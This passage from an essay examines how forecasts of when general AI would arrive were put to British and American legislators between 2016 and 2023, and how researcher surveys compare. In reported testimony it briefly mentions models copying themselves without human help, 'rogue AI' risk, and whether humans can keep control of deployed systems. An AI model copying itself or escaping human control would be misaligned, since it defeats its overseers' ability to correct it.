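Bostrom's view differed from Wooldridge's in emphasis. In July 2017 he spoke at a meeting held by two all-party groups, which are informal associations of members of both Houses, not committees of Parliament. *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a summary of the meeting by one of the groups, the APPG for Future Generations, reports that he saw a very real chance of general AI within the next few decades. The two views are compatible, because a field can make little progress for a long time and then a great deal. But a reader who saw only the statement about "little to no progress" would have expected general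 AI much later than one who also knew Bostrom's view.

The peers had historical grounds for scepticism. They recounted that researchers in the 1960s had promised to solve machine intelligence "within a generation", and that disappointment followed. They also described a 1973 review of the field for Britain's Science Research Council, led by the mathematician James Lighthill, who doubted that general-purpose AI would be achievable in the twentieth century, if at all. Lighthill was right about the twentieth century, but his "if at all", like the one Persons used in 2018, gave no date by which anyone could check it.

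In a later chapter, the peers reported that researchers and others connected with AI development blamed films and the press for drawing attention to threats that were "still remote", such as superintelligent machines. They cited John Naughton, a professor who studied the public understanding of technology, and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher. The peers attributed this claim about timing to their witnesses, but in their summary they themselves judged that the real opportunities and risks of AI were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature".

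The government replied on 28 June 2018, two days after Persons and Brockman testified in Washington. According to WiredGov's *Government's response to the Lords Select Committee AI report* (2018), it broadly supported the committee's recommendations and pointed to new bodies such as the Office for Artificial Intelligence and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The recommendations in the peers' summary dealt with subjects such as data, skills, visas and legal liability, and none depended on when general AI would arrive. Because a government replies mainly to recommendations, ministers had little reason to examine Wooldridge's claim, which appeared in the report's opening definitions. The claim had become part of the background to British AI policy without anyone having to defend it as a forecast.

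### The inquiries of 2023

ChatGPT was already in public use when the Commons committee began hearing evidence on the governance of AI. According to the House of Commons transcript of the first session, the chair had asked ChatGPT to suggest questions for the witnesses. They were Michael Cohen and Michael Osborne, who had also given evidence in 2016. On 22 February 2023 the committee heard from Google, BT and Microsoft (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). Neither panel in May 2016 had included an AI company.

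The vocabulary had also changed by August 2023, when the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), with a chapter called "A general-purpose technology". Economists use that term for inventions such as electricity that spread through the whole economy. A technology can be general-purpose in this sense and still fall far short of human abilities, so the heading doesn't imply that general AI had arrived or was close.

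In the Lords, the Communications and Digital Committee opened an inquiry into large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its chair, Baroness Stowell, limited the inquiry at the outset to how the models were likely to develop "in the next three years", with a focus on "the here and now", according to the UK Parliament transcript. This was a good way to get answers that people could later check, since the three years ended in 2026. But it also discouraged witnesses, including Stuart Russell, from discussing anything further off. Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, had long spoken about the arrival of human-level AI, and Price had quoted him in 2016 as saying that it would be "the biggest event in human history".

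A short horizon did not necessarily exclude human-level AI, either. According to the survey figures Cotton-Barratt gave in 2016, experts saw a 10% chance of it in the decade that included those three years.

When the committee published its report in February 2024, Stowell urged the government not to miss opportunities "out of caution for far-off and improbable risks", according to the technology news site DIGIT. The committee thought the British approach had become too narrowly focused on AI safety, LBC reported in *UK should be more positive about AI* (2024). Stowell's remark was about both timing and likelihood, but she specified neither the risks nor a date in it. A study of the next three years could support the conclusion that a particular danger was unlikely before 2026, but showing that the danger was far off would require studying a longer period.

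### Who cited surveys

| Date | Speaker | Words about timing | Event | Forecast cited | Wording in the committee's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | Huw Price, in writing | "more likely than not, well within this century" | Any intellectual task a person can do | Müller and Bostrom's survey | "continuing debate" |
| 24 May 2016 | Nick Jennings | "an extremely long way away" | General AI like that in films | None | "continuing debate" |
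| 24 May 2016 | Owen Cotton-Barratt | Even odds by 2040 to 2050; perhaps 10% in the 2020s | Human level in almost all domains | "a number of surveys" | "continuing debate" |
| 10 October 2017 | Michael Wooldridge | Not much actual progress | General AI | None | "little to no progress" |

Two of these four people cited surveys. Brockman, Comstock and Persons, who made the most notable claims in the American hearings of 2016 and 2018, cited none when they discussed general AI. These are far too few people to show a national difference, and both British examples come from a single inquiry.

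The witnesses' line of work is a better explanation. Price and Cotton-Barratt both belonged to institutes that studied the long-term risks of AI, and Bostrom, who helped run the survey that Price cited, directed the institute where Cotton-Barratt worked. An American committee that had invited one of their colleagues would probably have heard similar figures. Jennings and Wooldridge were computer scientists who relied on their own knowledge of the field. Their knowledge was useful, particularly on what existing systems could not do, but legislators who heard only one of them would not have learned from that testimony that many other AI researchers expected human-level AI by the middle of the century.

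## What the US Congress was told in 2023

In 2023, one Senate subcommittee heard within ten weeks that artificial general intelligence might be 50 years away and that human-level AI might be only a few years away. ChatGPT had been released the previous November, and several senators had tried it. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, said that a year earlier "we couldn't have had this hearing".

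Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. He held three hearings on AI between May and September 2023 and swore in the witnesses at each, as the committee customarily does. They therefore made their timeline claims under oath, whereas the transcript of the 2018 House hearing records no oath for Tim Persons or Greg Brockman. None of the 2023 witnesses cited a survey or a forecasting platform aloud when they discussed timing.

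### Altman and Marcus in May

According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal opened the first hearing, on 16 May, with a short speech that ChatGPT had written and voice-cloning software had read in his voice. He then quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, although the quotation was about humanity's survival, and asked all three witnesses about employment.

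The hearing's only date for AGI came in answer to this question, from Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a prominent critic of the field's main methods. He said that new technologies had always created new jobs but this one would be different, and that he didn't think anybody knew whether the change would take 10 years or 100. He said AGI would replace a large fraction of human jobs, but that "we're not that close" to it, "despite all of the media hype". A few sentences later he referred to the time when AGI arrives, "maybe let's say it's 50 years".

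Fifty years from the hearing is 2073. This should not be recorded as Marcus's median forecast, because "let's say" suggests that he picked a number for the sake of argument, and he had just said that nobody knew. "Not that close" is a firmer judgement, which Marcus supported by pointing out that existing systems were unreliable, could not really plan and had limited powers of reasoning. But he also predicted that people would laugh at these systems in 20 years, so he apparently expected AI to overcome many of those failings by 2043, though he did not say what work would remain for the 30 years after that.

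Near the end of the hearing, Blumenthal asked Marcus how soon self-aware AI would be practical. Marcus said he had "no idea", because nobody really understands what self-awareness is. He said current systems improved themselves modestly, and much greater self-improvement "could happen in 2 years, it could happen in 20 years", because researchers had yet to invent some of the basic methods. If it happened in two years, the machines could help with the remaining work and AGI would be unlikely to take another 48, so "50 years" makes Marcus sound much more certain than he was.

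Altman gave no date. He told Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, that the government needed a licensing scheme more for the approach to AGI than for existing models, and added, "this may take a long time. I'm not sure." Later he urged the senators to discuss the dangers of more capable systems and said of them, "I'm not sure how far away that is, but maybe not super far". The two remarks are consistent because they refer to different events. Systems well beyond GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, could arrive soon even if AGI took decades.

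Altman told Congress less about timing than Brockman, also of OpenAI, had told the House five years earlier, although OpenAI's systems had become far more capable. Brockman had said that AGI might come sooner than people commonly expected, and had used figures on computing power to explain why. Altman told Cory Booker of New Jersey that when OpenAI began, the view that AGI was even possible was "very outside the Overton Window", the range of opinions that people consider respectable. He said this had since "shifted a lot", but he was describing general opinion and did not say how far his own estimate had moved.

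Altman was more definite about OpenAI's plans. When Hawley asked about a public letter calling for a six-month pause on more powerful models, Altman said the company was not training GPT-5 and did not intend to start within six months. Anyone could check that later, but it concerned one company's schedule, not the state of the technology. Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked which abilities should bring a model under a licensing law. Altman suggested manipulating people's behaviour or beliefs and helping to create new biological agents. Like the milestones in the 2016 White House report, these criteria would have let Congress prepare for particular abilities without settling when AGI would arrive.

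The hearing also touched on a witness's financial interests, which disclosure rules had not captured in 2018. John Kennedy of Louisiana asked Altman whether he made a lot of money, and Altman replied that he was paid enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI. His answer is relevant, but a company that needs very large sums from investors can benefit from a belief that AGI is near even if its chief executive owns no shares.

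### Bengio's revised range

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. On 25 July he told the subcommittee that he had changed his mind. His revised view appears in four slightly different forms. Two are in his prepared statement, *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023), and two are in the official transcript of the July hearing. The transcript has the same main title as the May volume, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

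| Where | Earlier view | View in July 2023 | Whose view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the written testimony | "decades or even centuries away" | "within the next two decades, and possibly within the next few years" | Bengio and "other leading AI scientists" |
| Body of the written testimony | "between a few decades and a century" | "a few years to a couple of decades" | Bengio, Hinton and LeCun |
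| Opening statement, aloud | "decades or even centuries away" | "within a few years or decades" | "many top AI researchers, including myself" |
| Answer to Blumenthal, aloud | Not mentioned | "a few years", or "a couple of decades" | Bengio |

The opening statement is the vaguest because "a few years or decades" has no upper limit. A senator who had not read the written version could have taken it to include 2060 or 2070, while both written versions stop at about 2043. Bengio included the limit when he answered Blumenthal later in the hearing. The summary presents two decades as the main estimate and a few years as a further possibility, whereas the body gives a single range without favouring either end.

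The descriptions of the earlier view also differ. In the body, Bengio gave his own former estimate, which ended at a century. The summary and the opening statement described what people had previously thought, and the word "centuries" there makes the change look larger than his own revision was.

None of the versions includes a probability. Bengio called the range "plausible", which could mean he was 60% or 95% confident that it contained the answer. He was especially worried about the early end, "say, 5 years", because scientists, regulators and international bodies would probably need longer than that to prepare. This was a good way to use an uncertain forecast, because it drew attention to the date for which a lack of planning would do the most damage.

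His main reason for the change was a jump in ability that he and many other experts had not expected. He wrote that the methods behind ChatGPT were not revolutionary, but that combining them with huge amounts of data and computing power had produced this jump. He thought the current version had more or less reached the milestone Alan Turing proposed in 1950, at which people find it hard to tell whether they are chatting with a person or a machine.

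Being surprised usually gives a forecaster reason to be less certain, as well as reason to move the date. Bengio moved his dates so far that his old and new ranges barely overlap. He also became less certain, as he should have, if the ranges are compared in multiples, which is how forecasters often think. The latest date in the old range was about three times as far away as the earliest, if "a few decades" means 30 years. In the new range it was about seven times as far away, if "a few years" means three. Measured in years, he looks more certain, because the range shrank from perhaps 70 years to fewer than 20.

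Bengio thought researchers had mostly worked out how to produce intuitive intelligence but were still missing something to do with reasoning, and he did not claim that more data and computing would be enough. His own research led him to believe that researchers "could be close to a breakthrough". The early end of his range depends heavily on that belief, which senators had no way to assess, while the late end needs only ordinary progress over 20 years.

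### Did Hinton and LeCun agree?

In the body of his written testimony, Bengio names Hinton and LeCun as sharing the new range. An estimate shared by three Turing Award winners is more persuasive than one winner's estimate, but neither Hinton nor LeCun was at the hearing, and Bengio did not quote either of them on dates. In the summary, he says only that all three had revised their estimates, and he attributes the new range only to himself and other scientists he does not name.

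Bengio also wrote that Hinton believed researchers probably had all the necessary ingredients already, while LeCun and Bengio believed they did not. All three could still accept the same wide range of dates, but Hinton would have more reason to favour the early part. LeCun's position is harder to infer, because Bengio described only himself as believing that a breakthrough on reasoning might be close. If LeCun expected a long search for the missing piece, he would choose a later date. The passage is good evidence of what Bengio thought in July 2023, but it should count as one expert's forecast, not three.

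Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the senators that "many researchers now see AGI on the horizon", but gave no date and did not say how many researchers he meant. He said that the large language models behind chatbots were not AGI but "a piece of the puzzle", and that nobody yet knew what shape the piece was or where it fitted. He defined AGI as machines that match or exceed people "in every relevant dimension". Bengio's definition of human-level AI required machines to match or exceed people only at most cognitive tasks, so it could be met years before Russell's even if the two men agreed about everything else.

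Russell's best evidence for an early date was financial. He estimated that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, and called this "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". He had seen figures suggesting that AGI start-ups were receiving about $10 billion a month, roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation. Spending on that scale makes researchers more likely to find the missing pieces, if ordinary research can find them, but it is weak evidence of how many pieces are missing.

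His written testimony, as Blumenthal recounted it, included a story about the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed the prospect of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Blumenthal concluded that people repeatedly underestimate human ingenuity. The White House report of 2016 had used Herbert Simon's premature forecast about chess to suggest the opposite. Both stories are true, but a legislator could find others to support almost any date, so they are better evidence that eminent scientists can be confidently wrong than that AI will arrive at a particular time.

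### Amodei's two to three years

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, gave the most specific warning of the July hearing. He described short-term risks, such as bias and misinformation, a medium-term danger that people would misuse systems with growing scientific ability, and a long-term danger of truly autonomous models. His estimate of two to three years applied to the medium-term danger, particularly biological weapons, and not to AGI.

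Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for six months to study whether AI could help people make biological weapons. Amodei said that some of the steps require knowledge that isn't on Google or in textbooks, which helps prevent attacks. He said existing AI tools could supply some of this knowledge, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". A "straightforward extrapolation" to the systems he expected in two to three years suggested "a substantial risk" that AI would fill in all the missing pieces, allowing many more people to carry out large-scale attacks.

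The period he described ran from July 2025 to July 2026. He predicted a dangerous ability, so the absence of an attack by then would not show that he was wrong. The prediction could also come true without AGI, since a system could know a great deal about biology and still be poor at most jobs.

The extrapolation is the hardest part to judge. Amodei did not tell the senators how many of the missing steps AI could already supply or how quickly that number was growing, and a six-month study gives only a short trend to extend. He also described specialised knowledge as "one of the things" that kept people safe. If an attacker also needs materials and practical laboratory skill, a model that supplied all the knowledge would remove only one obstacle. He said that the US officials Anthropic had briefed found the results disquieting, but the members at the hearing had to take the underlying evidence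 on trust.

Amodei repeated the estimate several times under questioning, and it became stronger. His opening statement described a "substantial risk", but he later said the dangers were "likely to come in 2 to 3 years". A 20% chance of a catastrophe would be a substantial risk, but few people would call it likely. When Hawley asked each witness for recommendations, Amodei said that for the biological risks he "would really target 2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The start of 2024 was five months away, but he was explaining how soon Congress needed safeguards in place, so he may have been allowing a margin for error rather than revising his forecast.

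He was less precise about the risks from "truly autonomous models", which he put more than two to three years away, but perhaps not "a whole lot more than that". Shortly afterwards he cited both estimates in telling Hawley that moving chip production to the United States would take perhaps five to seven years, so the new factories might open only after the most dangerous systems had arrived. By the end of the hearing he was placing the risk that models would copy themselves without human help at "some unspecified period" after the biological risks.

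This was the closest Amodei came to forecasting human-level AI, but autonomy differs from general ability. A computer virus, for example, copies itself without being intelligent. Amodei's example of early autonomy was AutoGPT, software that uses a chatbot to take actions on the internet. He said such systems were not particularly effective yet but might be "a taste of the future".

### How Blumenthal restated the dates

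Before any witness spoke at the July hearing, Blumenthal summarized the written testimony, which he had already read. He said "a number of you have put the timeline at 2 years" before some of the most severe biological dangers appeared, adding that it might be shorter. In the spoken evidence that followed, only Amodei gave a timeline for biological dangers, and he said two to three years. Blumenthal had left out the three-year figure and attributed one witness's estimate to several.

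His second restatement was much bolder. After the first round of questions, he said he thought the witnesses all agreed that superhuman AI was not decades away. He added that it was "perhaps just a couple of years away". No witness had said this. Amodei's short date was for AI that could help with biological weapons, Russell had given no date, and Bengio's range for human-level AI extended to a couple of decades. Superhuman AI also requires more than human-level AI, though Bengio argued in writing that human-level AI would probably lead to it, because digital systems can learn from many sources at once and copy themselves easily.

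Bengio politely corrected Blumenthal within minutes, saying that there was "a lot of uncertainty" and that it could be a few years or a couple of decades, "because, you know, research is impossible to predict". Amodei, who answered first, had said only that autonomous models were more than two to three years away. Russell answered last and did not mention the date. Quoting Blumenthal's sentence alone would therefore credit the three experts with a forecast that none of them had made.

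Bengio then said that, by his calculations, the right regulation could reduce the probability of a "rogue AI" by "maybe a factor of 100". A legislator cannot tell from this how large the danger is without knowing the original probability, since a hundredfold reduction could be from 10% to 0.1% or from 1% to 0.01%. But the estimate is a strong argument for regulation to anyone who accepts it, whenever they expect such an AI to arrive.

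Blumenthal had been more restrained in May. When Altman said that more capable systems were "maybe not super far" away, Blumenthal replied that the increased danger from them "certainly may be closer than a lot of people appreciate". This was close to what Altman had said, but Blumenthal prefaced it with "having talked to you privately", so his public claim about timing was based partly on a conversation that nobody else could examine.

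Legislators had simplified forecasts before, as Nicola Blackwood did in the Commons in 2016. But the chairs of the earlier hearings had talked of "decades", while Blumenthal favoured the earliest dates he heard. Those dates supported his case for acting faster than Congress had on social media, and he had opened the July hearing by calling for "real laws, enforceable laws". Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota also took the evidence as a reason to act quickly. When Russell said he had spent three years negotiating with a technology company for access to its data, she replied, "We don't really have 3 years to spare on AI, it sounds like", and Russell agreed.

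### Musk's estimate in the House

At a House Armed Services hearing the same month, Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, relayed Elon Musk's estimate that AI at or beyond the human level was "five to six years" away, which would mean 2028 or 2029. Musk, who had just announced his own AI company, xAI, was not there to define his terms or say how confident he was, so the witnesses had to respond without that information.

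Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, called the estimate "aspirational". This fairly describes a date from someone trying to build the technology, but ambitious dates are sometimes met, and "aspirational" is not an alternative estimate. Haniyeh Mahmoudian, an AI ethicist at the software company DataRobot, went further and said it was "obviously not five years". Taken literally, this rules out arrival by July 2028 but allows almost any later date, including the sixth year in Musk's estimate.

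In the same month, Bengio told the Senate that five years was a real possibility. Mahmoudian could reasonably have thought Bengio was wrong, but "obviously" was too strong a word for a date that a leading researcher considered plausible. The two witnesses appeared before different chambers, so neither had to answer the other.

Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers, called AGI a distraction. Fei-Fei Li had taken a similar view before the House in 2018. A committee that oversees the armed forces has good reasons to concentrate on the AI that US rivals already have, but whether AGI also deserved its attention depended partly on how soon AGI might arrive.

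### "Science fiction" in September

At the Judiciary subcommittee's third hearing, on 12 September, William Dally testified that "uncontrollable artificial general intelligence is science fiction, not reality", a statement that included no date. Dally was chief scientist of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI developers use. Miller (2023) recorded the hearing in *Transcript* for the news site Tech Policy Press.

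Dally argued that an AI model is a computer program that takes an input and produces an output. He said it cannot do harm unless somebody connects the output to something harmful, so people "will always decide" how much power to give it. This argument is about control and would apply equally whether AGI arrived in 2025 or 2125. Listeners could easily have heard it as a claim that AGI was remote, because the phrase "science fiction" suggests something far off.

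Blumenthal misheard Dally's remark in another way. He told Dally, "you said that autonomous AI is science fiction", and added that science fiction "has a way of coming true". Dally replied that he had meant AI that gets out of control, and that autonomous AI already existed, for example in vehicles. He said people could keep control by placing a human between the model and any grievous harm.

That is sensible advice, but it depends on everyone following it. Outside programmers had created AutoGPT, which Marcus and Amodei both described to the subcommittee, by connecting a chatbot to the internet so that it could act with less supervision. Dally himself said people could keep control "as long as we're careful about how we deploy AI". His argument supports that conditional claim, but not a promise that people will always be in charge.

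Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, urged lawmakers to "resist the idea that AI is inevitable" and to ask whether particular systems should exist. His point matters for the dates in the record because a forecast of when AGI will arrive usually assumes that nobody stops its development, and Congress was one of the few bodies that might have stopped it. In May, Booker had dismissed the proposed pause by saying "nobody's pausing", and Marcus, who had signed the letter calling for it, agreed that it was unrealistic.

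The next day, senators met technology executives at the first of the AI Insight Forums organised by Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader. The forums were not formal hearings. Miller recorded that Hawley praised Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, for answering questions in public at the September hearing before joining the private meeting. Participants also supplied written statements, which should be treated separately from testimony because no witness gave them under oath and no senator tested them in open session.

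### The 2023 claims by date

The years in the last column count forward from each hearing and take "a few" to mean about three.

| Date | Speaker | Words about timing | Event | Years implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Gary Marcus | "maybe let's say it's 50 years" | AGI | About 2073 |
| 16 May | Gary Marcus | "2 years", or "20 years" | Much greater self-improvement | 2025 to 2043 |
| 16 May | Sam Altman | "may take a long time. I'm not sure" | AGI | None |
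| 16 May | Sam Altman | "maybe not super far" | More capable systems | None |
| July | Ro Khanna, relaying Elon Musk | "five to six years" | AI at or beyond the human level | 2028 to 2029 |
| July | Haniyeh Mahmoudian | "obviously not five years" | The same | After July 2028 |
| 25 July | Yoshua Bengio, in writing | "a few years to a couple of decades" | Equal to or better than people at most cognitive tasks | About 2026 to 2043 |
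| 25 July | Stuart Russell | "on the horizon" | Equal to or better than people in every relevant dimension | None |
| 25 July | Dario Amodei | "2 to 3 years" | Substantial risk that AI supplies all the missing steps for biological attacks | 2025 to 2026 |
| 25 July | Dario Amodei | "maybe not much longer than that" | Truly autonomous AI | Some time after 2026 |
| 25 July | Richard Blumenthal | "perhaps just a couple of years away" | Superhuman AI | About 2025 |
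| 12 September | William Dally | "science fiction, not reality" | Uncontrollable AGI | None |

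## What surveys of AI researchers said

The figures that Owen Cotton-Barratt gave MPs in May 2016 matched those from Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's survey, which ran in 2012 and 2013. Researchers ran at least six more surveys by the end of 2023. The surveys' dates for a 50% chance of reaching the AI milestone in question ranged from 2040 to 2164. Most of that range comes from differences in the questions, since different questions in a single survey could produce dates a century apart.

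### The surveys available in 2016

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, wrote to about 550 people, of whom 170 (31%) replied. The four groups were: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of two Oxford conferences on AGI, members of a Greek professional association, and the 100 most-cited living authors in the field. They were asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

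Cotton-Barratt's range of 2040 to 2050 reflects differences between the groups. The median date for a 50% chance was 2040 among people from the AGI conferences and between 2048 and 2050 in the other three groups. The AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 responses, and their attendees are unusually committed to building general AI. The most-cited authors' median of 2050 better represents the view of the field's leading researchers, although only 29 of those authors replied.

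People who think the question is confused may not answer it. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part in what he called "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents to reply, to check whether such refusals had distorted the results, but only three did. Their answers gave no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but the sample was too small to settle the matter.

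A short version of the results appeared in 2014, so every witness from 2015 onwards could have cited them.

Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI published a rival poll on 20 September 2016, three weeks before the White House report. He asked senior researchers when superintelligence would arrive, and 80 replied, a rate of 41%. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none of them chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. (AI Impacts is a research group that studies when advanced AI might arrive.)

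Etzioni's poll and Müller and Bostrom's are mostly compatible, although *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply published in MIT Technology Review, says Etzioni argued that his results refuted Bostrom's. Etzioni asked about superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds people's in virtually every domain. That should come later than the machine Müller and Bostrom asked about, which does most jobs as well as a typical person. Somebody who expected such a machine in 2040 and superintelligence in 2055 would have chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll, an answer that covers both 2045 and 2500. The real disagreement is over whether these machines will ever exist. A quarter of Etzioni's respondents said superintelligence never would, while only 4% of Müller and Bostrom's said the chance of their less demanding machine would never reach 50%.

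### The 2016 survey and its successors

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed a more clearly defined group. They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 of them (21%) replied in May and June 2016. The combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance within nine years (by 2025) and a 50% chance within 45 (by 2061). It gave full automation of labour a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122 (by 2138).

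HLMI here covers every task, but Müller and Bostrom had used the term for a machine that matches a typical person in most professions. The 2061 forecast was therefore for a harder milestone than the 2040 forecast, and a reader who compared them could easily have concluded, wrongly, that researchers had become more pessimistic.

No witness at the 2016 hearings could have used these results, because the paper did not appear until May 2017. AI Impacts' web page about the survey is dated December 2016, but it includes text from the following June. In *Some survey results!*, Grace (2017) apologised for the delay and explained that the team had worried that releasing the results earlier would make them less newsworthy to academic publishers.

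By the House hearing of June 2018, the results of *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* were well publicized. The BBC, *The Economist* and *New Scientist* had covered the paper, and it came 16th in a ranking of the most discussed academic articles of 2017. Tim Persons and the GAO can therefore be faulted for not citing it, although their forum of experts took place only two months after it appeared.

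Toby Walsh, whom the House of Lords later cited on "still remote" threats, asked a broader range of experts an almost identical question in 2017. Grace and colleagues reported that the median dates in his survey for a 50% chance were 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists. This agreement suggests that the 2016 result was not limited to people who work on machine learning.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of a 2019 survey. Using a definition close to OpenAI's, the survey asked when machines would collectively be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks. Of the 2,652 researchers contacted, 524 took part. The forecasts did not appear until June 2022, too late for the congressional commission that reported in 2021.

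*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes how Grace's team repeated the 2016 survey in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023. The date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. After ChatGPT's release, it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in the 2023 survey. That survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but this doesn't seem to explain the change, because respondents who had published at the original two conferences gave very similar answers to the other respondents.

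The 2022 survey results were published that year, so witnesses at the 2023 Senate hearings could have cited an even chance of HLMI by 2060. The 2047 estimate was not yet available, because that survey took place after the last of those hearings and the paper appeared on 5 January 2024, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

| Survey | Responses | Event | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | Public from |
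|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 (31%) | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2022 | 2040 | 2014 |
| Etzioni, 2016 | 80 (41%) | Superintelligence | Not asked | Not asked; 92.5% chose over 25 years or never | September 2016 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 (21%) | HLMI | 2025 | 2061 | May 2017 |
| | | Full automation of labour | 2036 | 2138 | |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 738 (17%) | HLMI | 2029 | 2060 | 2022 |
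| | | Full automation of labour | 2050 | 2164 | |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | HLMI | 2027 | 2047 | January 2024 |
| | | Full automation of labour | 2037 | 2116 | |

### Why similar questions gave dates decades apart

The puzzling gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation of labour was more than 60 years in all three of Grace's surveys. The team assigned the two questions at random to different people, so the gap doesn't mean that anyone contradicted themselves. But random groups from the same population should have given similar answers.

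The most likely cause is that respondents asked about "all occupations" had just been thinking about a particularly hard case. They had first given dates for automating truck drivers, shop assistants, surgeons and AI researchers, then named an existing job that would be among the last to be automated. Respondents who received the HLMI question were asked it directly. The plain medians in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) fit this explanation. For a 50% chance, respondents gave 50 years for AI researchers, 100 years for the hard job they had named and 90 years for all occupations. People asked directly about every task gave 40 years, which is 10 years sooner than the date for AI researchers, even though "every task" includes an AI researcher's work.

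Other explanations seem weaker. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, but few people would add more than 60 years to allow for a war or an economic collapse. 80,000 Hours suggested that respondents might have imagined people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, even after machines became better at everything. But the survey's instructions excluded work in which being human is an advantage in itself, so this explanation requires many respondents to have disregarded them. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote that they did not know what caused the gap.

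Answers also depended on whether respondents were asked for a year or a probability. Half gave the year by which an event would reach a stated probability, and the other half gave the probability of the event by a stated year. In 2016, the median answer in the first group was a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years, while the median in the second group was a 30% chance within the same period. In 2023, the two methods put the 50% date at 2040 and 2057. The team calculated the published date of 2047 by fitting a curve to each person's answers, from both groups, and averaging the results.

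Asking for a year may encourage people to assume that the event will happen, while asking for a probability makes it easier to express doubt. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in earlier research on which method gives more accurate forecasts, so averaging the two was reasonable, but it does not remove the effect of phrasing. If a change of phrasing can move the answer by 17 years, most respondents probably had no settled view. A legislator should have treated 2047 or 2061 as the middle of a very wide range, even before considering whether the researchers were right.

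### Who answered, and how far they disagreed

At least 79% of the people Grace's team contacted in each survey did not take part. This matters only if they would have given different answers. In 2016, the team compared respondents with a sample of 399 non-respondents. Respondents averaged fewer citations (about 2,700 against 4,500) and fewer years in the field (8.6 against 11.1). But neither citations nor seniority predicted the date respondents gave, so including more senior people would probably not have changed the result much.

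In the 2023 survey, people who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. This could have made the forecast dates too late, because researchers at AI companies may see powerful systems before the public does. But the team found that most such background differences had no significant link with forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

The team also tried to avoid attracting enthusiasts by describing the topic vaguely in its 2023 invitations and paying each participant $50. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. This eases the concern about bias but raises one about expertise, since most respondents were forecasting something they had not thought about in depth. AI research, such as building a better image classifier, does not require predicting the field's progress over 40 years. *Artificial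 General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, points out that even knowledgeable experts have no track record of predicting AGI. Superforecasters do have a track record, but on questions with much shorter time horizons.

A median also doesn't show how much researchers disagreed. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median date for a 50% chance was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because some people gave very late dates. In the 2016 survey, respondents with first degrees from China gave HLMI a 50% chance within 28 years, while those with first degrees from the United States gave it the same chance within 76 years. A committee that invited only American-educated researchers could have expected to hear much later dates than one that invited only Chinese-educated researchers, even if both groups worked in the same laboratories.

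Researchers seem not to have realised how much they disagreed. According to Grace, more than half of those asked in 2016 thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. A witness could therefore have sincerely reported a consensus that did not exist. The White House report's claim that private-sector experts agreed on "at least decades" may have been such a mistake.

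### How accurate were the shorter forecasts?

Researchers in the 2016 survey also forecast when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks, and they expected many of them within a few years. These forecasts are the best available test of their judgement. The table gives the median year by which researchers expected a 50% chance of success, among the half of respondents who were asked to name a year. The 2022 forecasts and most of the achievement dates come from Alexander's 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly*.

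| Task | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | Achieved | Miss in 2016 | Miss in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
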